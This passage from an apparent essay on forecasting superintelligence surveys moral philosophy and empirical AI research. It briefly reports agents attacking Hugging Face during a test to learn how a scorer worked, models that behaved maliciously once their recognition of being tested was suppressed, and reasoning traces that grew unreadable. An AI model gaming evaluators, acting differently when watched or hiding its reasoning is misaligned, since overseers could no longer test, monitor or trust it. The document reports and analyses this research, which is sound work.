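4. What they require is good for humans.

Someone who gives the first claim an even chance of being true, and each later claim an even chance if the earlier ones are true, should give all four together one chance in 16. People who are confident that morality is objective will put it higher, but they too should worry about the fourth claim, which the young Yudkowsky accepted might be false. If a chicken's suffering really mattered as much as a person's, a perfectly moral machine might begin by closing the farms, and many humans would think it had gone wrong.

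The two views lead to different forecasts. A Kantian should expect superintelligences with very different origins to come to share the same values, whatever their makers intended. But she can't say what those values will be unless she already knows the moral truth, and she will be tempted to substitute her own opinions. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers noticed a similar temptation in Murray Shanahan's suggestion that superintelligent beings might reach a view of philosophy close to Wittgenstein's and to Buddhism, the views Shanahan himself found most attractive. Chalmers joked that, by the same reasoning, they would certainly be dualists like him. He thought it more likely that they would have kinds of insights nobody had anticipated.

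A Humean should expect the values of superintelligences to vary with their origins. She can't infer a machine's values from its intelligence, but she may be able to learn them by studying how people made it. She should also expect those values to last, since an agent usually has reason to protect its present aims.

In principle, people could test this. If machines with quite different starting goals all arrived at the same morality and acted on it even against their own interests, that would be evidence for Kant's view. Agreement alone wouldn't be enough, because the machines might agree only because they had all learned from human writing, and almost any agent that needs partners has a reason to keep its promises. The test would also be dangerous, because if Hume was right, the machines could keep goals that harm people.

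### A status above persons

Even if posthumans shared human morality, that morality might not treat humans and posthumans as equals. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Most people think that persons have a higher moral status than mice, and that it can therefore be right to sacrifice a mouse to save a person but not the reverse. In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan asked whether enhanced beings could likewise have a higher moral status than persons.

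Buchanan doubted that a posthuman could have a higher moral status than a person, because he thought of personhood as a threshold. On a broadly Kantian view, persons have their status because they can act for moral reasons and answer for what they do. Some people do this much better than others, but they aren't more fully persons, and we don't give them two votes or save them first from a fire. A posthuman that reasoned a thousand times better than anyone alive would have passed the same threshold by a wider margin. To have a higher status, it would need a different kind of capacity, and Buchanan found no convincing account of what it could be.

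Agar replied in 2013 that one threshold of moral status doesn't rule out a higher one. Stones have no moral status, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more, so he thinks it reasonable to expect a status above persons. He isn't surprised that nobody can describe it, since a mouse can't describe what makes persons special. He concluded that people should avoid creating beings with this status, or "post-persons", because it might then be permissible to sacrifice ordinary persons for their benefit.

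This argument generalizes from very few cases, and Dennett's objection to comparing humans with rats also applies to mice, since humans can at least ask what a higher status would require. Still, if the answer depends on a concept people can't form, Buchanan's failure to find it is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

In practice, it would be hard for anyone to recognise the basis of a higher status. A posthuman might claim to have a capacity that gave it stronger claims than ours, and add that we couldn't understand the capacity without having it. The vampires said the same, but the posthuman would have more to gain if we believed it. Aristocrats and slaveholders also claimed a higher status, and said the people beneath them were unfit to judge the grounds for it. Humans would be right to ask for a good deal of evidence.

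People might not need to understand a posthuman's capacity completely to judge whether it gives the posthuman a higher moral status than theirs. Suppose the posthuman could state a principle that explained why persons matter more than mice, and show that the same principle implied that it matters more than persons. People could check the comparison between persons and mice against cases they know. A general understanding of the capacity might be enough to assess the claim about the posthuman, since we accept that a bat's pain matters without knowing how it feels to the bat. But we are confident that the bat feels something, and we might not know whether an artificial mind feels anything.

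## How well human analogies have predicted AI systems

Nobody can check a forecast about a superintelligence yet, but researchers have checked some of the many forecasts about AI systems that people have made by reasoning from human behaviour. This is only a partial test, because most present systems are not superhuman overall, even if some beat everyone at chess or find proofs that mathematicians had missed. Language models also learned from human writing, so human analogies should work better for them than for a mind that did not. An analogy that works for a chatbot may therefore still fail for a superintelligence, but if it fails even for a chatbot, there is less reason to trust it for a less humanlike mind.

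### What people expect a model to get right

A student who can solve differential equations can nearly always add fractions, so her examiner doesn't check. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied whether people reason about language models in the same way. They asked people how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after guesses on questions from 79 tasks.

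For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their guess. When they did, they were fairly consistent. A small language model trained on the survey answers could tell pairs that changed people's guesses from pairs that didn't about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It also predicted that people would revise their guesses more readily after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

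But consistent guesses can still be wrong. In one case, people who saw the model Llama-2 correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it couldn't. Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can therefore give its users worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard problem might trust it with all three subjects. If she asks the same number of questions on each, a third of the answers will be wrong. She would have used the weaker model only for arithmetic and had no wrong answers.

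Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched what each could do. GPT-4 ranked first for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, but last for a user who wants to be 99 per cent sure. However, the scores at that level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the ranking there doesn't mean very much.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a list. They used people's judgements to estimate the percentage of people who would fail each question. The models got fewer questions right as the questions got harder for humans, so these estimates predicted the models' performance quite well.

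No question was so easy that the models could be relied on to answer it correctly. A model that could add numbers with 50 digits might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The later models declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead, which people checking them often accepted. The checkers caught mistakes reliably only in easy additions and in many of the anagrams, which anyone can check by counting letters.

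These results are dated, because Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering or use tools such as a calculator, and people have since had years of practice with chatbots. But the human analogy held only partly for the models they tested. The models mostly did worse on questions that people found harder, as you might expect of systems that learned from human writing. Yet a model that could answer hard questions might still fail easy ones, which is much less common in people. Someone who knew only that the models had human origins couldn't have predicted which of these human patterns would carry over.

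### Rating the question as well as the machine

An average score doesn't help much with particular questions. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 questions. A forecaster could infer that it would get about 12 of them right, but not which 12. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to do better by measuring what each question requires:

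1. They wrote 18 scales for different demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a subject, or working out what somebody else believes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.
2. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.
3. They gave the questions to 15 language models, and estimated from the results how high a level of each demand a model could meet.
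4. They trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a new question correctly.

If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because its second ability is at level 2 and the question requires level 4. Someone who knew only the model's average ability might expect it to succeed. The program's predictions were better than those of programs that used the text of the questions, especially on kinds of task that were new to it.

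Two of the scales measure features of a question that are unrelated to what people usually call ability. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have seen a common one in training. The other is how much work the question contains. A model that gets each simple addition right 95 per cent of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time.

Zhou and colleagues took many of their scales from human psychology but didn't assume that all of it would apply to AI. "Working memory" and "processing speed," for example, are useful for comparing people but of little use for describing AI systems. The researchers found that larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. Sloman had recommended this trait-by-trait approach, and it produced better forecasts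 than assuming that AI systems are generally like or unlike humans could have.

It also counts against the stronger versions of Vinge's view, because the forecaster doesn't need to understand how the model reaches its answers. But she does need a model to test and someone who can judge how demanding a task is. Judging that will be difficult for tasks far beyond any human.

### Strange intelligence

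In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) think we should expect these uneven abilities. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is stranger than either. A strange intelligence can be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at another, and it can combine great insight with silly mistakes even within a single subject.

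One definition of intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so equally reasonable scoring methods might give the same system very different scores. Humans look general partly because we choose tasks that suit us. We can't sense electric fields in water, and nearly all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea.

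A single silly mistake therefore doesn't show that a system is stupid. Researchers can make an image classifier label a picture as something completely different by changing it in tiny ways that no human would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that the classifier is responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, though critics have taken such errors as proof that it never understood the pictures. Humans have optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a mind without them. Given Chalmers's warning about correlated abilities, a high IQ score also doesn't show that an AI is good at other things.

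This is a good argument against ranking present systems on a single scale, and against comparisons that depend on one, such as the claim that a superintelligence will be as far above us as we are above goldfish. It is less effective against the idea of superintelligence itself. If a system beat the best humans at every task anyone cared about, it would rank above them however people weighted the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this is unlikely as long as machines are built differently from us, because we will probably keep some advantages. That may be true, but those advantages might not matter in a contest.

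Their view is also of limited use for forecasting. Calling AI systems "strange" gives a forecaster reason not to expect a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but she would still need something like the 18 scales to predict the actual pattern.

### Consistent mistakes and random ones

Many of the worst forecasts about superintelligence involve a machine that pursues the wrong goal with great skill. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail in this way or more randomly.

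They split a system's errors into bias, which is the same each time, and variance, which isn't:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a system's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose two heating systems are meant to keep a room at 20 degrees. One always heats it to 23, while the other heats it to 23 half the time and leaves it at 17 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first system's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second system's average temperature is exactly right, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. If you know the first system is set to 23, you can predict the temperature perfectly, but no single setting would let you predict the second.

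The researchers usually gave a model each task at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, questions about safety, and repairs to real software. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a family of Qwen models of different sizes. In every setting, errors were less coherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also less coherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

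The effect of a model's size depended on the task. Larger Qwen models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about equally coherent or less so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

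Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If they are right, this is a problem for two of the main positions. Yudkowsky predicts outcomes by assuming that a capable agent will steer reliably towards some destination, and Omohundro's argument about resources assumes that a machine consistently does what serves its goal. The software tasks were measured by which tests the finished code passed, so two quite different repairs that passed the same tests counted as the same outcome. This leaves little force in the objection that an agent's methods can vary while its result stays the same, as when a strong chess player wins with different moves.

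But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is due to variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more predictable. If total error falls from 10 to 2 and the part due to variance falls from 4 to 1.5, error-incoherence rises from 40 to 75 per cent, although the model's behaviour varies less. Hägele and colleagues also show that averaging up to 32 answers to the same question reduces variance, but they note that this is often impractical for a machine acting in the world, which can't undo its actions and try again.

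They also say that their tasks probably didn't give the models badly specified goals. If developers reward the wrong thing, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model would learn the wrong goal accurately. Yudkowsky worries most about this case, which these experiments didn't test.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. If METR is right, a forecaster would have predicted the agents' behavior better by asking what their training had rewarded than by asking what a human hacker would want.

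### Whether networks sort the world alike

Systems can behave similarly for different reasons, so some researchers look inside the networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They expect this to happen even if one network learns from pictures and another from text.

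One way to test this is to give two networks the same thousand items and list, for each item, the ten others that each network represents as most similar to it. If the networks' lists were unrelated, the two lists for a given item would share an entry about one time in ten. Real networks' lists overlap far more than that, and Huh and colleagues found that the overlap is greater between more capable networks.

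However, larger networks can score as more similar just because they are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for this by measuring how high the scores were after the items had been shuffled, when any remaining similarity was due to chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the networks' overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours were. Similarly, two people might agree that a wolf is most like a dog and a fox, but disagree about how alike the animals are.

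The dispute continues. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that convergence can disappear because of how the correction handles a network's many layers, so the networks may still converge overall. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that still show convergence after the correction compare different things from those that don't, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

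*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a more damaging comparison. Untrained networks scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612, so much of the similarity seems to come from the networks' shared design. The trained networks were most alike in how they processed a question, and much less alike in how they got from the question to an answer. They were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning tended to fail.

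There is fairly good evidence that different networks come to group things in similar ways, which makes Davidson's point about translation a little more plausible. If a new kind of mind also groups wolves with dogs, an interpreter has somewhere to start. There is much less evidence that networks reason alike, and none of this is evidence that they want the same things or that they resemble us. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mentioned the connection with brains only in passing.

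The networks' agreement does not refute Roden either. He allowed that people might discover limits on posthuman minds by studying particular systems, and a shared way of grouping things could be one such limit. But these networks all learned from pictures and text that people had produced, and most had similar designs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from their agreement, and inferring what every possible mind must be like would be just as risky.

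### A workspace that nobody designed

Stronger evidence that AI systems resemble humans comes from global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's work happens in separate processes that we aren't aware of. A small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where many processes can use it, and this is the information we can talk about and reason with. You can say what you plan to cook tonight, for example, but not how you keep your balance.

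Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They measured how a small change in a model's internal activity would affect the words it might produce later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. This gave them a list of the words the model was primed to produce at any moment, whether or not it went on to produce them. When they asked a model to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers, but "halfway" and "done" appeared on the list as it counted.

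They had searched only for information that the model could put into words. They then found that the same information had other properties of the human workspace:

- The model could hold a concept there when somebody told it to.
- It used the information for reasoning in several steps, and could apply it to many different tasks.
- Most of the network's activity took place elsewhere. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

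The analogy also led to a testable prediction. If a model reasons with the things it is ready to say, then changing what it would say should change how it behaves, even when it doesn't say it. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new concepts from its workspace. This is among the best evidence so far for the view that human experience carries over to AI, and it doesn't depend on the persona selection model.

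One important difference is that information in the brain's workspace circulates back to the processes that supplied it, while in a language model it passes through the layers in one direction. It also isn't clear that the model has anything like the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything, so their work doesn't help us understand what it would be like to be such a model.

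A bigger problem for forecasters is that the method can only find concepts that correspond to a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that another intelligence could differ from us both in what it knows and in the distinctions it uses to organise that knowledge. If a network used a distinction that people have no word for, the method would miss it or show the nearest human word, making the network look more familiar than it was.

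The method has shown that outward behaviour can be misleading. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace, suggesting that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these concepts, the model sometimes behaved maliciously, which it hadn't done before. People also behave better when they think someone is watching, so the human analogy was a reasonable guide here. The result also means that forecasters can't assume a system will behave after its release as it did in testing.

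### Reasoning that people can't follow

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for a while this seemed to make them easier to understand than people, who can't show anyone their thoughts. This advantage shows signs of shrinking.

In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained mainly by rewarding correct answers, without first giving it examples of reasoning to imitate. The model learned to solve difficult problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. Later that year, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 used ordinary English words such as "overshadow" and "vantage" in its reasoning in ways that made little sense to human readers.

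One might expect this if developers reward only the final answer, because nothing keeps the reasoning readable. A shopper writing a list for herself also uses abbreviations that nobody else could follow. But a couple of examples don't establish a trend, and developers can encourage readable reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which lowered the model's scores only slightly. A company in a hurry may not want to give up even that much performance.

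The evidence from inside the networks is compatible with the evidence from their written reasoning, because a model could have a workspace full of human concepts and still write notes that only it could use. Together they suggest that understanding a machine's reasons may come to depend less on reading what it writes and more on measuring its internal activity. This weakens the hope that a superintelligence would simply think aloud in English, and gives some support to the mild form of Vinge's claim, that superhuman minds would be less understandable than past inventions.

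### Trends and particular cases

Forecasts that make no use of human analogies have often done better. The average error of a language model at predicting text tends to fall along a smooth curve as the model grows:

error ∝ N^(−α)

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network and α is a constant that researchers estimate from smaller models. If α were 0.1, a network ten times as large would make about 21 per cent less error, and one a hundred times as large about 37 per cent less. In its technical report on GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI said that it had accurately predicted the finished model's error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

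The forecast is remarkable but very limited. The same number could describe a model that was good at law and bad at chemistry, or the reverse, and it can't be used to predict whether the model will flatter its users. Similarly, an insurance company can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Individual surprises tend to cancel out in a total, but a single catastrophe would not be offset this way.

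Even trends in ability can mislead about the speed of progress. METR measures the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The slower rate multiplies the length by about 3.6 in a year and the faster one by about 17. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Someone who had extended the older trend would have correctly predicted that AI systems would manage longer and longer tasks, but would have expected this to happen much more slowly than it did.

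In these forecasts, researchers repeatedly foresaw some effects of greater intelligence, which contradicts the view that none can be foreseen. The forecasts are much less of a problem for Vinge's claim, which was about what happens after machines surpass us. METR's method also has a limit there. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. It could add longer tasks, but if a machine did something that no person could do in any amount of time, METR would have no human time to compare it with.
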